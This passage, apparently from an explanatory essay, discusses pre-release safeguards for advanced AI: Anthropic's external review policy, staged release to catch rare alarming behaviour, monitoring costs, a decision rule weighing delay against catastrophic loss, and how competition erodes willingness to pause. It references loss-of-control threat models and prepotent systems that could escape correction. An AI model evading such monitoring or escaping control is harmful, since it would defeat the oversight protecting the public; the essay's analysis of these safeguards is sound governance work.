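Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and it lets them publish their disagreements. However, a review is mandatory only when the trust requests one, or when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may act before their findings appear. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. Reviewers would offer stronger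 protection if they could delay a release.

Staged release can reveal behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something alarming once in 100,000 tasks, there is about a 1% chance of seeing it in 1,000 test runs. A first stage with a million tasks would produce about ten cases while access was still limited. The developer must retest whenever it adds tools, permissions or computing budget, or when someone else publishes a method the system could use, as Group B did in Critch and Krueger's scenario.

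Retesting needs to keep pace with progress. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. If time horizons double every four months, they grow nearly threefold in six months. Staged release also fails for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* adds that people might not be able to detect or recover from the most severe incidents after release, so monitoring cannot replace pre-release checks.

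### False alarms, rivals and errors nobody can undo

All these checks have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and the company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. In the example with a 60% detection rate, 95 of the 125 flagged systems are safe. Holding those back would delay useful products and research, and staff who see mostly false alarms may start ignoring them.

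A simple rule compares the two errors. Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous, c the cost of delaying a safe one, and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Releasing is the better choice on average only if

p < c / (c + L)

If the loss is 20 times the cost of delay, the limit is about 4.8%. A developer could then release a system after a pass that lowered p to 2.3%, but not after one that left it at 5%. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the limit is about 0.1%, and neither pass would justify release. For a prepotent system that humanity could not survive, the ratio would be far higher. Applied mechanically, the rule would then forbid release unless p were almost exactly zero, which no test can establish. The rule is more useful for deciding how much evidence to seek than as an automatic veto. Developers can often gather that evidence during a delay, and they can reverse a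 mistaken delay.

Competition makes delay look less worthwhile. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous system, holding back avoids only a fifth of the expected loss. Suppose releasing a dangerous system would do 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The highest probability of danger at which release still looks justified then rises from 4.8% to 20%. Two companies that reason this way about each other could both release systems that neither would have released without a rival.

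Anthropic's position has shifted in this direction. In 2023 it rejected the idea that a danger in its language models could be acceptable because other companies' models posed it too. It now commits to delaying highly capable models when it has a significant lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong argument for safety. In other cases it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one. It reasons that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a similar earlier warning that incomplete enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage.

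Delaying the release of a system that may be prepotent can help even if, as developers reasonably fear, a rival releases a similar one later. People could use a few extra months to become better able to stop such a system. Companies that rent out computing power could start checking their customers, and governments could agree on how to respond. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. These third parties could hold competing companies to the same standard, so that none could justify a release by pointing to what the others were about to do.
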